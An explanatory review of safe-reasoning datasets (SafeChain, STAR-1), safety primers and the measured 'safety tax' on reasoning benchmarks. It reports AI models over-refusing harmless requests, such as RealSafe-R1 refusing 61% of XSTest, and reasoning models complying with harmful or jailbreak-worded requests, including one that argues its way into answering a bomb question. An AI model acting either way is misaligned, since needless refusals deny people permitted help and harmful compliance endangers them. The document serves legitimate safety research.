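# Safe-reasoning datasets and safety primers for reasoning models

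## Reasoning models, safety training and how its cost is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long train of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and the DeepSeek-R1 series are the best-known early examples. Developers built these models mainly for mathematics, code and science, where working in steps raises accuracy. The models often comply with harmful requests that an ordinary chat model would refuse. Researchers have found that training them to be more cautious can make them worse at mathematics, science and code. Two families of methods aim to avoid this loss. One fine-tunes the model on examples of safe reasoning, and the other places a short safety phrase at the start of the reasoning. Comparing them requires measuring both safety and the loss of capability, and both measures are less precise than they appear in published tables.

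### What a reasoning model writes, and how it learns to

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the basic operation as *T, A = M(x, C)*, where the model *M* produces a thought *T* and an answer *A* from a prompt *x* and a context *C*. The thought is also called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. DeepSeek models put it between an opening and a closing "think" tag, and this part of the output is called the think block. The model writes the trace and then the answer as one continuous text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on everything before it, so the whole trace is part of the answer's context. DeepSeek-R1 shows the trace to the user, but OpenAI's o-series hides it, which is one reason why research on the safety of traces relies so heavily on open models.

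The survey finds no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and earlier chat models. They differ in how they are trained. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems and receives rewards based on a simple check, such as whether the final number is right. Distillation is a shorter route, in which a strong model writes traces and answers and developers train another, usually smaller, model on that text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on the open Qwen and Llama families. Researchers in this field usually test their methods on two of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

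Distillation is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. In fine-tuning by imitation each example holds a request *x*, a trace *r* and an answer *a*, and the training adjusts the model's weights *θ* so as to make the given trace and answer more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood of trace and answer given the request:

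$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,r,a)} \log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid x) = -\sum_{(x,r,a)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *π* is the probability that the model assigns, *y* is the trace followed by the answer, and *y_t* is the *t*-th token of *y*. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training on text close to what the model would have written therefore changes the model little. Only the tokens of the trace and answer count towards the loss, not those of the request, as *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly for its own training.

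### How learning to reason can weaken refusals

A chat model learns to refuse late in its training, from examples or feedback on harmful requests. If a developer then fine-tunes it on long solutions to mathematics and coding problems, every example ends with a full answer. This fine-tuning shifts the weights that produced refusals along with all the others, and the loss above has no term to preserve behaviour that the new examples leave out.

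The reasoning trace may open a second route to harmful answers, one that a model replying immediately doesn't have. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb "out of curiosity". While reasoning, the model may classify the intent as harmless and then answer.

The cleanest evidence for the loss of refusals comes from *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025), which compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the safety-trained chat model from which DeepSeek made it. GPT-4o picked the safer response in each of 350 pairs of responses that an automatic safety judge had flagged. The chat model won 45.7% of the comparisons and the reasoning model 32.3%. The drop is real but moderate, and because the pairs were selected, these figures are not rates for harmful requests in general.

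In the STAR-1 paper, Wang and colleagues report larger gaps, but these are harder to interpret. Across four safety tests, the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average safety rate of 85.0%, compared with 55.7% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For the smallest Qwen models, the figures were 81.6% and 35.8%. But SafeChain's list of source models shows that DeepSeek built its 8B model on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, not the Instruct version, so it had no safety tuning to lose. The small distilled models therefore have weak refusals, but only the 70B model's refusals can be described as weakened.

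### Two ways of adding caution

A safe-reasoning dataset is a set of requests, each paired with a reasoning trace and an answer that a judge has marked safe. The developer fine-tunes the reasoning model on it with the loss given above, which trains the model to reproduce every token of the trace and the answer. SafeChain, with 40,000 examples, and STAR-1, with 1,000, are two such datasets. Most of the design choices concern who writes the traces, how long they are, whether they cite a written policy, and how strictly they are filtered.

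In an invented training example, a user asks, "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" The reasoning trace might be, "The user wants to read someone's private messages without consent. That would invade her privacy and may be illegal, so I shouldn't explain how. I could suggest talking to her about the worry." The answer would then decline and make that suggestion.

A safety primer is a short fixed phrase at the start of the think block that turns the reasoning towards safety. SafePath (Jeung et al.) uses the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". A developer can train the model to write the phrase when a request looks harmful, or insert it while the model runs, without any training. In both cases the developer provides no example text for the rest of the reasoning, so the method works only if the model can reason sensibly about safety once prompted.

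With the same request about the flatmate, the think block would open with "Let's think about safety first." The model would generate the rest. It might remark on privacy and then refuse or, on a bad run, give the instructions.

The two approaches can harm reasoning in different ways. Training a model for thousands of steps to imitate traces about harmful requests can change how it writes about everything, including algebra. A primer changes far less text, but it can still hurt performance if it appears before a harmless problem and cuts the reasoning short.

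### The tests and the judges

Researchers often use three collections of harmful requests. StrongReject contains plain requests that violate AI providers' usual policies. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Language models wrote them using tactics taken from real conversations. BeaverTails is a large set of questions and answers with human labels for harm. The usual reasoning tests are MATH-500, AIME 2024 (the thirty problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination), the "Diamond" portion of GPQA, and a code test, most often HumanEval or the similar MBPP.

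| Test | What it holds | Items | Standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Plain harmful requests | 310 (short version: 60) | 2.8 points (6.5) |
| WildJailbreak | Adversarially worded harmful requests | 250, drawn at random | 3.2 points |
| BeaverTails | Questions of varying risk | 1,000, the first in the set | 1.6 points |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 2.2 points |
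| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 30 | 9.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics | 198 | 3.6 points |
| HumanEval | Short Python programming tasks | 164 | 3.9 points |

The last column gives the largest possible standard error, √(0.25/*n*), for a test of *n* items scored right or wrong. At a score of 90%, the error on MATH-500 falls to 1.3 points. WildJailbreak has a further weakness as a test because SafeChain also drew its training requests from that collection.

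A program can check a mathematical answer against a key, but someone or something has to judge whether a response is safe. The judge is almost always another model, because traces are long and there are many tests. Jiang and colleagues ran a pilot to choose theirs. They gave the 60 requests in the short version of StrongReject to six reasoning models, labelled the 360 responses by hand as safe, unsafe or unsure, and discarded the unsure ones, which left 272. Searching for stock refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 70.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, 80.9% for a classifier from the HarmBench project, and 88.2% for Llama-Guard, a model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. STAR-1 adopted Llama-Guard because of this result.

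An agreement of 88.2% means that about 32 of the 272 labels were wrong, in a sample that excluded the ambiguous quarter and contained no jailbreaks. If Llama-Guard errs equally often on two models, the errors partly cancel when the models are compared. They may not cancel if safety training has changed the style of the responses, and the pilot covered only models that had not yet been trained with any of the methods discussed here.

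With such a judge, the safety rate is the share of responses to harmful test requests that it marks safe, so higher is better. Jeung and colleagues instead report a harmful score, where lower is better. On StrongReject, they used the 60-request version and had GPT-4o grade each response by whether it refused and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. On BeaverTails, they used that project's own classifier, BeaverDam. A harmful score of 40 is therefore not equivalent to a safety rate of 60%. Safety rates from the same judge can also differ. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on StrongReject, before any safety training and with the same decoding rule, SafeChain reports 46.6% safe and STAR-1 reports 59.1%. SafeChain cites the 2023 paper on Llama-Guard and STAR-1 cites a 2024 one, so a newer version of the judge may account for the gap. Results also depend on whether the judge reads the reasoning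 trace or only the final answer, because the trace can set out harmful details before the answer refuses.

A model that refused everything would score 100% on all these safety tests. XSTest guards against that. It contains harmless requests that look harmful on the surface, of the type "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?", and a model that refuses them is guilty of over-refusal. Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o sort the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and compute

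$$\text{share not over-refused} = \frac{N_{\text{full compliance}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial refusal}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The differences between methods can be very large. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports false refusal rates on the harmless part of XSTest of 3% for a distilled R1 model with no safety training and 61% for RealSafe-R1, a fine-tuned model. RealSafe-R1 also had an average safety rate of 97% on two sets of harmful requests, so it would look close to ideal if only safety were measured.

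### The safety tax

The remaining cost is the loss of reasoning ability. Jeung and colleagues credit the name "safety tax" to a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues. The definition used from here on is the plain difference

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy after safety training} - \text{accuracy before}$$

on the same test, where "before" refers to the base model, meaning the reasoning model as it stood before the safety method touched it. A negative value is a tax. A model that solved 450 problems of MATH-500 before and 440 after has gone from 90% to 88%, so Δ is −2 points.

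Sun and colleagues define the tax slightly differently, as max(0, before − after), so a loss is positive and any gain counts as zero. This makes sense as a quantity to minimize in training, but it is awkward for interpreting noisy results. Suppose a safety method has no effect on reasoning, and the measured difference scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 13 points, roughly what two independent runs on AIME would give. Chance gains could not offset chance losses, so the average reported tax would be about 5 points (0.4 times the standard deviation). With the signed difference, gains and losses cancel over repeated measurements.

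### How far an AIME score can move by itself

AIME 2024 is the test on which papers most often report large drops in accuracy after safety training, because it is the hardest of the common tests and leaves the most room to fall. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If each problem is an independent trial with probability *p* of success, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/30). At *p* = 0.5, this is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points, so a 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from roughly 32% to 68%.

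Three groups have published AIME scores for R1-Distill-Llama-8B before any safety training. Their results on other tests help explain those scores.

| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before safety training | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (STAR-1) | Jeung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% (5 solved) | 33.3% (10 solved) | 53.3% (16 solved) |
| MATH-500 | 86.6% | 81.0% | 90.4% |
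| HumanEval | 45.1% | 76.8% | – |
| MBPP | 28.3% | – | 43.4% |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy (temperature 0) | No temperature given with the tests |
| Software | No framework named for AIME | OpenAI's simple-evals, with the protocol of the s1 paper | DeepSeek's evaluation framework |

Chance could explain a step from 5 problems to 10, or from 10 to 16, since each is about one and a half standard errors of a difference. The settings must have contributed to the gap between 5 and 16, which is 37 points, or more than three standard errors, and too large for chance to explain comfortably. Even this calculation overstates the role of chance, because the 9-point standard error includes variation in which problems are on the test, and all three groups used the same thirty.

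Decoding is the first possible explanation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, whereas the default configuration of the distilled R1 models samples at a temperature of 0.6, which sometimes selects less probable tokens. Over thousands of tokens, greedy decoding can make a model repeat a line of reasoning until it reaches the token limit, and an unfinished response counts as wrong. Jeung and colleagues probably ran DeepSeek's framework with the default sampling, though they do not say so in their account of the reasoning tests. If so, that would help explain why their figure is the highest.

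The decoding method cannot explain why the SafeChain and STAR-1 figures differ by a factor of two, since both papers used greedy decoding. A limit on response length is a plausible cause. Harder problems draw longer traces, so a tight limit would lower scores much more on AIME than on MATH-500. This fits the table, where SafeChain reports the higher score on MATH-500 and the lower one on AIME. SafeChain states no limit for these tests, however, so this remains a guess. The prompt wording and the rule for extracting the final answer could also differ. For the coding tests, SafeChain does state that it applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. Code has to reuse its variable names, so the penalty may be part of why SafeChain's HumanEval score is 32 points below STAR-1's, a gap far outside that test's sampling error.

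The gaps vary, so a reader cannot correct for them by a fixed amount. For the sister model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, STAR-1 and SafePath both report 46.7% on AIME, SafeChain reports 40.0%, and Sun and colleagues report 56.7%. Comparing one paper's score before safety training with another's score after it can therefore show a loss or gain of almost any size.

Comparisons within one paper are sounder because the settings stay fixed, but they are still noisy. After training on SafeChain, the 8B model in that paper went from 5 problems solved to 13, a gain of 27 points, while its MATH-500 score fell by 3. The run before training probably went unusually badly, perhaps because of loops that the fine-tuning happened to break, since training a model to decline harmful requests is unlikely to teach it competition mathematics.

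A before-and-after comparison on the same problems depends on how many the model newly solves and how many it newly fails. If, after safety training, a model fails 6 AIME problems it used to solve and solves 3 it used to miss, the net change is −3 problems out of 30, or −10 points. The standard error is √(9 − 9/30)/30, which is again close to 10 points. A 10-point drop on a single run of AIME is thus compatible with no real loss of accuracy. Averaging over many sampled answers to each problem would reduce the error, but SafeChain and STAR-1 both used greedy decoding, which yields only one answer per problem.

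## The SafeChain dataset and the first measurements of the safety tax

In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues released SafeChain, which they called the first safety training set written as long reasoning. They fine-tuned two reasoning models on it and reported that both became safer without losing performance in mathematics or code. A month later, in *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger model on part of the same data, and its score fell on all three of their reasoning tests. They said this contradicted the SafeChain result, but the two sets of numbers are closer than that suggests, and the remaining differences have several possible causes.

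### Building SafeChain

The requests came from WildJailbreak, which contains four kinds of request. Plain harmful requests openly seek something dangerous, and adversarial harmful ones use a jailbreak to disguise a similar aim. Plain harmless requests share keywords with harmful ones or touch on a sensitive subject innocently. Adversarial harmless requests look like jailbreaks but have no harmful intent. Jiang and colleagues drew 12,500 requests of each kind.

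R1-Distill-Llama-70B (R1-70B) then generated five responses to every request, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. Jiang and colleagues kept a request only if Llama-Guard, the safety judge, labelled all five responses safe. For each remaining request, they kept one of the five at random.

| Kind of request | Drawn | In the finished set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% |
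| Adversarial harmless | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% |
| Plain harmful | 12,500 | 8,591 | 68.7% |
| Adversarial harmful | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74.4% |
| Total | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80.0% |

The round total and the two identical counts suggest that Jiang and colleagues trimmed the surviving set to a target size, so the true pass rates may be a little higher than those in the last column. Harmless requests make up 55% of the finished set and are there to keep the model answering questions that only look dangerous.

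Requiring all five responses to be safe is strict. A request that R1-70B answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being kept, and one that it answers safely 50% of the time has a 3% chance. The rule also protects against errors by the judge, since Llama-Guard would have to miss five unsafe responses to keep a request that R1-70B consistently answers unsafely.

The drawback is that the rule removes the requests that R1-70B answers safely only some of the time, which are the ones where an example would help a smaller model most. The remaining requests were probably mild. At least 69% of the plain harmful requests in the training pool passed, but when Jiang and colleagues tested R1-70B on the 60-request version of StrongReject, it gave five safe responses out of five to only 33% of the requests. It did so for 52% of 50 WildJailbreak test requests, compared with at least 74%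 of the adversarial harmful requests in the training pool.

Llama-Guard checked only for safety. A needless refusal of a harmless question would pass the filter, and so would a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues reprint a typical SafeChain example, a response to a request for classified details of FBI investigations. The trace covers possible reasons for the request, the illegality of sharing such material, and the harm it could do, then outlines a polite refusal. The answer that follows is a four-sentence refusal. Responses in the dataset average 1,049 tokens, and the longest has 16,370. In the version of their paper published in July 2025, Jiang and colleagues put the cost of generating all the responses, about 258 million tokens, at roughly $200.

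### The same requests answered by GPT-3.5

To test whether the long reasoning mattered, Jiang and colleagues built a comparison set, WJ-40K, with the same 40,000 requests and safe responses from GPT-3.5, which writes no long reasoning trace. Its responses average 250 tokens, about a quarter of the length of SafeChain's. They fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-7B and R1-8B) on each set for two passes through the data, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

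GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and LiveCodeBench contains harder programming problems from recent competitions. The figures in the table are percentages. Higher is better except on XSTest, where the figure is the share of requests refused.

| Test | R1-7B before | R1-7B + SafeChain | R1-7B + GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B before | R1-8B + SafeChain | R1-8B + GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
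| StrongReject, safe | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 49.6 | 61.2 | 96.8 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 97.2 |
| XSTest, refused | 3.2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
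| MBPP | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 answers made both models very safe but badly damaged their reasoning. LiveCodeBench scores fell by 25 points on R1-7B and 23 on R1-8B, and MATH-500 scores fell by 17 on R1-8B. These losses are well outside sampling error. Training on SafeChain did not change LiveCodeBench scores.

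This comparison holds the requests fixed, but the GPT-3.5 responses are shorter, contain no reasoning trace and come from a different, more cautious model. The experiment can't separate the effect of leaving out the reasoning from the effect of using a different model to write the responses. The pattern of losses does point towards the missing reasoning, because scores fell most on LiveCodeBench, where problems need long reasoning, and did not fall on the short tasks of HumanEval.

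Jiang and colleagues conclude that SafeChain preserves performance on every test and may improve some scores because its text resembles the data used to train these models. The first claim is roughly right. The largest drop on a sizeable test is 3.4 points, for R1-8B on MATH-500, or about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples. A real loss of a few points could easily go undetected in these results.

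The claim about improvement is weakly supported. Jiang and colleagues cite MATH-500, where R1-7B solved one more problem out of 500. The larger gain is on HumanEval, where R1-7B rose by 24 points after training on SafeChain. But it also rose by 23 points after training on the GPT-3.5 answers, which contain no long reasoning. More likely, the score before training was artificially low, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues applied a repetition penalty to code.

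After training on SafeChain, R1-8B's mean score over the six reasoning tests rises from 48.5% to 54.3%. Its AIME score rises from 16.7% to 43.3%, probably because the first run was unusually bad, and this distorts any average that includes it. Without AIME and HumanEval, the mean falls from 57.4% to 56.9%.

### How much safety SafeChain bought

After training on SafeChain, R1-7B still gave unsafe responses to 47% of the StrongReject requests. The experiment should have made the model look safer than this, because the training requests came from the same collection as one of the tests, and the same judge filtered the training data and scored the models.

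The gain was probably small partly because of R1-70B, the model that wrote the examples. On the full StrongReject and WildJailbreak tests, R1-70B was safe 55.3% and 67.2% of the time. After training on its examples, R1-7B reached 53.4% and 61.2%, and R1-8B reached 62.3% and 62.8%, which is close to the same level. Keeping only a teacher's safe responses can in principle produce a student safer than the teacher, but here the filter also removed the harder requests, so the students saw few examples of how to handle them.

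Response length may explain part of the gap to the GPT-3.5 answers. Jiang and colleagues judge the trace and the answer together, and in 22.4% of the StrongReject responses they examined from the R1 models, an unsafe trace led to a safe answer. A short refusal with no trace contains less text that could be judged unsafe. Jiang and colleagues also found that forcing an empty think block gave both untrained models safety rates above 99% on StrongReject, though this also removes the reasoning.

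SafeChain caused clearly less over-refusal than the GPT-3.5 answers. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests, it raised R1-8B's refusal rate from 2.0% to 2.4%, which is one extra refusal. The GPT-3.5 answers more than doubled refusals on both models, though from a low starting point.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues asked whether a developer could add safety after reasoning training without losing accuracy. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which another research group had made by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on reasoning traces. Huang's group compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each.

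For the first set, they took 1,000 plain harmful requests from SafeChain, with their long reasoning traces and answers. For the second set, DirectRefusal, they took 1,000 harmful BeaverTails questions with refusals from an existing collection and put the same six-word thought before every refusal, "I should not answer this question!" One example pairs the request "Say something bad" with that thought and a brief refusal.

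They trained all the model's weights for five passes over either set, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They then measured accuracy on three reasoning tests and asked the model 1,000 BeaverTails questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that the BeaverTails project's own classifier marked harmful.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
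| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Huang and colleagues write that average accuracy fell by 7.09% with SafeChain and 30.91% with DirectRefusal. Both figures match their table, but they are percentage points. The relative losses are 11% and 49%. They also report that the harmful score fell by 29.1% and 59.6%, which are again percentage points. The first of these should be 29.6, since the score fell from 60.4 to 30.8.

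Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 43 points, leaving it 16 points below the chat model it came from, so the safety training more than undid the gain from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues do not report how long the model thought about mathematics problems afterwards, but it had probably learned to stop thinking early, as the models that learned from GPT-3.5's short answers may have.

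The evidence for a SafeChain tax is weaker. On AIME, the model solved 9 problems instead of 12. Because the average gives each test equal weight, those three problems account for 3.3 points of the 7.09-point average loss. The rest comes from 14 fewer correct answers on GPQA (out of 198) and 21 fewer on MATH-500. Treating the scores before and after as independent samples gives the average loss a standard error of about 4.5 points. The MATH-500 drop is the strongest evidence, at a little over two standard errors, and scores fell on all three tests. A real loss is likely, but its size could be anywhere from very small to about twice the reported figure.

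Huang and colleagues give an example that illustrates the safety tax and shows how mild some BeaverTails questions are. The question is how to say the "f word" in Spanish. Before safety training, s1.1-32B reasoned its way to a correct answer. After training on SafeChain, it still attempted an answer, but it offered several other vulgar words and wrongly concluded that no direct equivalent existed. The classifier marked both answers as offensive. The model trained on DirectRefusal declined to answer.

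They then repeated the experiment on two other 32B models, this time using only GPQA to test reasoning. DeepSeek-32B is DeepSeek's own distilled Qwen model. LIMO-32B, from another group, was fine-tuned on a small set of selected reasoning examples.

| | GPQA before | GPQA after SafeChain | GPQA after DirectRefusal | Harmful score before | Harmful score after SafeChain | Harmful score after DirectRefusal |
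|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 51.52 | 35.35 | 60.4 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.56 | 54.55 | 40.40 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 41.41 | 34.85 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues describe these results as the same trend. That is fair for DirectRefusal but not for SafeChain, which lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points without reducing its harmful score.

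They also state that all three models came from the same Qwen chat model, and argue from this that reasoning training raised each model's harmful score. However, the SafeChain paper lists the plain pretrained Qwen2.5-32B as the source of DeepSeek-32B. The chat model's harmful score of 16.7 is therefore a fair baseline for s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B but not for DeepSeek-32B.

### How far the two papers disagree

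MATH-500 and AIME are the only reasoning tests that both groups used, and only MATH-500 is large enough to be informative. After SafeChain training, MATH-500 scores changed by +0.2 points (R1-7B), −3.4 points (R1-8B) and −4.2 points (s1.1-32B). The last two results are practically the same, but Jiang and colleagues count the R1-8B result as preserved performance, while Huang and colleagues count the s1.1-32B result as degradation. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from R1-8B's 27-point rise on AIME.

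Some disagreement remains. Jiang and colleagues found no loss on LiveCodeBench, while Huang and colleagues found a loss of 7 or 8 points on GPQA for two models. The two experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 40,000, of which 55% are harmless | 1,000, all plain harmful |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
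| Models | Two DeepSeek models of 7B and 8B | One DeepSeek model and two others, all 32B |
| Reasoning tests | Three of mathematics, three of code | AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA |
| Safety tests | StrongReject and WildJailbreak | BeaverTails |

The lack of harmless requests could well be the cause. In the full dataset, more than half of the examples show the model reasoning at length and then giving a useful answer, which is also what a mathematics problem requires. In the subset of 1,000, every request is harmful and nearly every response will be a refusal. Training on this subset could weaken the model's habit of working towards an answer, with nothing in the data to maintain it.

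The higher learning rate used by Huang and colleagues is another possible explanation, since each step moved the weights up to five times as far. Their training wasn't necessarily heavier overall, though, because they showed their models only 5,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 80,000 for Jiang and colleagues.

Greedy decoding may also have hidden a loss of reasoning accuracy in the SafeChain paper. If fine-tuning broke some of the loops that greedy decoding causes, the model would solve some problems it had previously failed, offsetting any it now failed because of weaker reasoning. Sampled decoding causes fewer loops, so this offset would be smaller and the loss would be visible.

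### Later tests of SafeChain

Three later papers trained R1-7B on SafeChain again, and all three report that this kind of training weakens reasoning. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 32,000 tokens per response, which makes loops and cut-off answers much less of a concern. They describe the reasoning scores after SafeChain as far below the original model's.

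In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of fine-tuning on safe-reasoning data in general, including SafeChain, and add that the safety gain is limited. They used LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

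*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also used LoRA, on R1-7B and three other models, and reports a drop of about 20% on GSM8K and MATH-500, even though the training data included extra reasoning problems from the LIMO set. This counts against the idea that harmless reasoning examples are enough to prevent a loss. All three papers report an effect in the same direction as Huang and colleagues did. Its size varies between experiments, from no loss on MATH-500 for R1-7B in Jiang and colleagues' test to about 20% here, so no single figure for the dataset is reliable.

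The effect on safety varied by model. Chen and colleagues measured how often six models failed to refuse a StrongReject request, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

| Failure to refuse on StrongReject | Before | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 67.0% | 48.7% |
| R1-7B | 66.0% | 45.2% |
| R1-8B | 52.9% | 38.8% |
| R1-14B | 50.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0% | 51.6% |

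The four initially least safe models improved, while the two Qwen3 models, which started out much safer, became worse. All six ended between 39% and 52%. R1-70B, which wrote the SafeChain responses, was unsafe on 44.7% of StrongReject requests in Jiang and colleagues' test. The tests used different judges, so the levels are only loosely comparable, but the results fit the idea that training on SafeChain moves a model's level of caution towards that of R1-70B. This would also explain why LIMO-32B, the safest of Huang and colleagues' three reasoning models, did not become safer. On WildJailbreak, the source of the training requests, all six models improved, by 8 to 25 points.

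Jia and colleagues likewise found small or negative changes in safety for R1-7B on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. On explicit content, for example, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is safest. They suspect that loosely filtered data is the cause.

### Whether familiar text costs less

DeepSeek-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B and 8 for LIMO-32B. Huang and colleagues conjecture that DeepSeek-32B lost less because SafeChain's text, which came from R1-70B, another of DeepSeek's distilled models, resembled its own. Safety data close to a model's own text might then do less damage to its reasoning.

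The training loss gives a reason to expect this, since training on text to which a model already assigns high probability barely changes its weights. By the same reasoning, such text should also improve safety less, and it did. SafeChain lowered the harmful score by 8.6 points for DeepSeek-32B, compared with 29.6 for s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the trade-off still holds. The small drop in reasoning accuracy may show only that the training had little effect of any kind.

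The difference in losses is also too small to support the conjecture. On GPQA's 198 questions, a loss of 1 point is about 2 questions and a loss of 7 points is about 14. Each loss has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 6-point gap between the two models could be due to chance. DeepSeek also trained its distilled models on far more reasoning text than s1.1-32B or LIMO-32B received, and a skill learned from many examples may be harder to lose. A proper test would keep the model and the requests fixed and change only how familiar the responses are.

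Jiang and colleagues came close to such a test while looking for a way to save money. They had R1-7B write 20% of the SafeChain responses and then trained it on the mixture. Its StrongReject safety rate reached 43.8%, compared with 53.4% for the original set and 36.4% before training, so more than half of the gain disappeared. Replacing a fifth of the examples with useless ones should have removed only about a fifth of the gain. The small model's responses may therefore have been worse in some way as well as more familiar, though sampling error could account for part of the drop. Jiang and colleagues did not measure this model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the familiar text reduced the safety tax.

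*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later made the missing comparison on the smaller s1.1-7B. Training on the original DirectRefusal dataset lowered the model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on a version rewritten to be closer to the model's own text lowered it only to 48.7%.

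## The STAR-1 dataset of 1,000 policy-based examples

R1-70B wrote SafeChain's examples, which contain whatever reasons the model happened to give for refusing. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, instead trains a model to reason from rules written in advance. STAR-1, which Wang and colleagues built in 2025, applies the same idea to open models with only 1,000 examples. Training on it made five distilled R1 models much safer, and its creators measured little loss of reasoning ability, but the models also refused many harmless requests.

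### Deliberative alignment

According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which announced the method of that name, earlier safety training had two weaknesses. Chat models had to answer without time to think through difficult cases. They also had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples, because developers used the written policy to produce the labels but never showed it to the model.

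OpenAI trained its models in two stages to recall the relevant safety policy from memory, rather than putting the policy in every prompt. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Deliberative Alignment*. The detailed policy for a single category of harm runs to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the policies for all categories together would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Reading pages of policy would also slow down replies to harmless requests.

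The first stage uses imitation to fine-tune a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. Each training request has a category label, such as self-harm. The policy for that category sets out when to comply, when to refuse and when to give a "safe completion", such as emotional support and helpline numbers for someone who mentions suicide. Guan and colleagues put the policy in the prompt, told the model to cite the relevant passages, and collected its reasoning trace and answer. They had a second model, also given the policy, score each response several times. They used the lowest score, because any one reading might miss a fault, and kept the responses that scored well. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the original model on the remaining prompts, traces and answers.

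If *s(c)* is the policy for category *c*, the model writes each trace and answer *y* with the policy in view but learns to produce it from the request *x* alone:

$$y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, s(c)), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. To lower it, the model has to supply from memory the rules that it could previously read.

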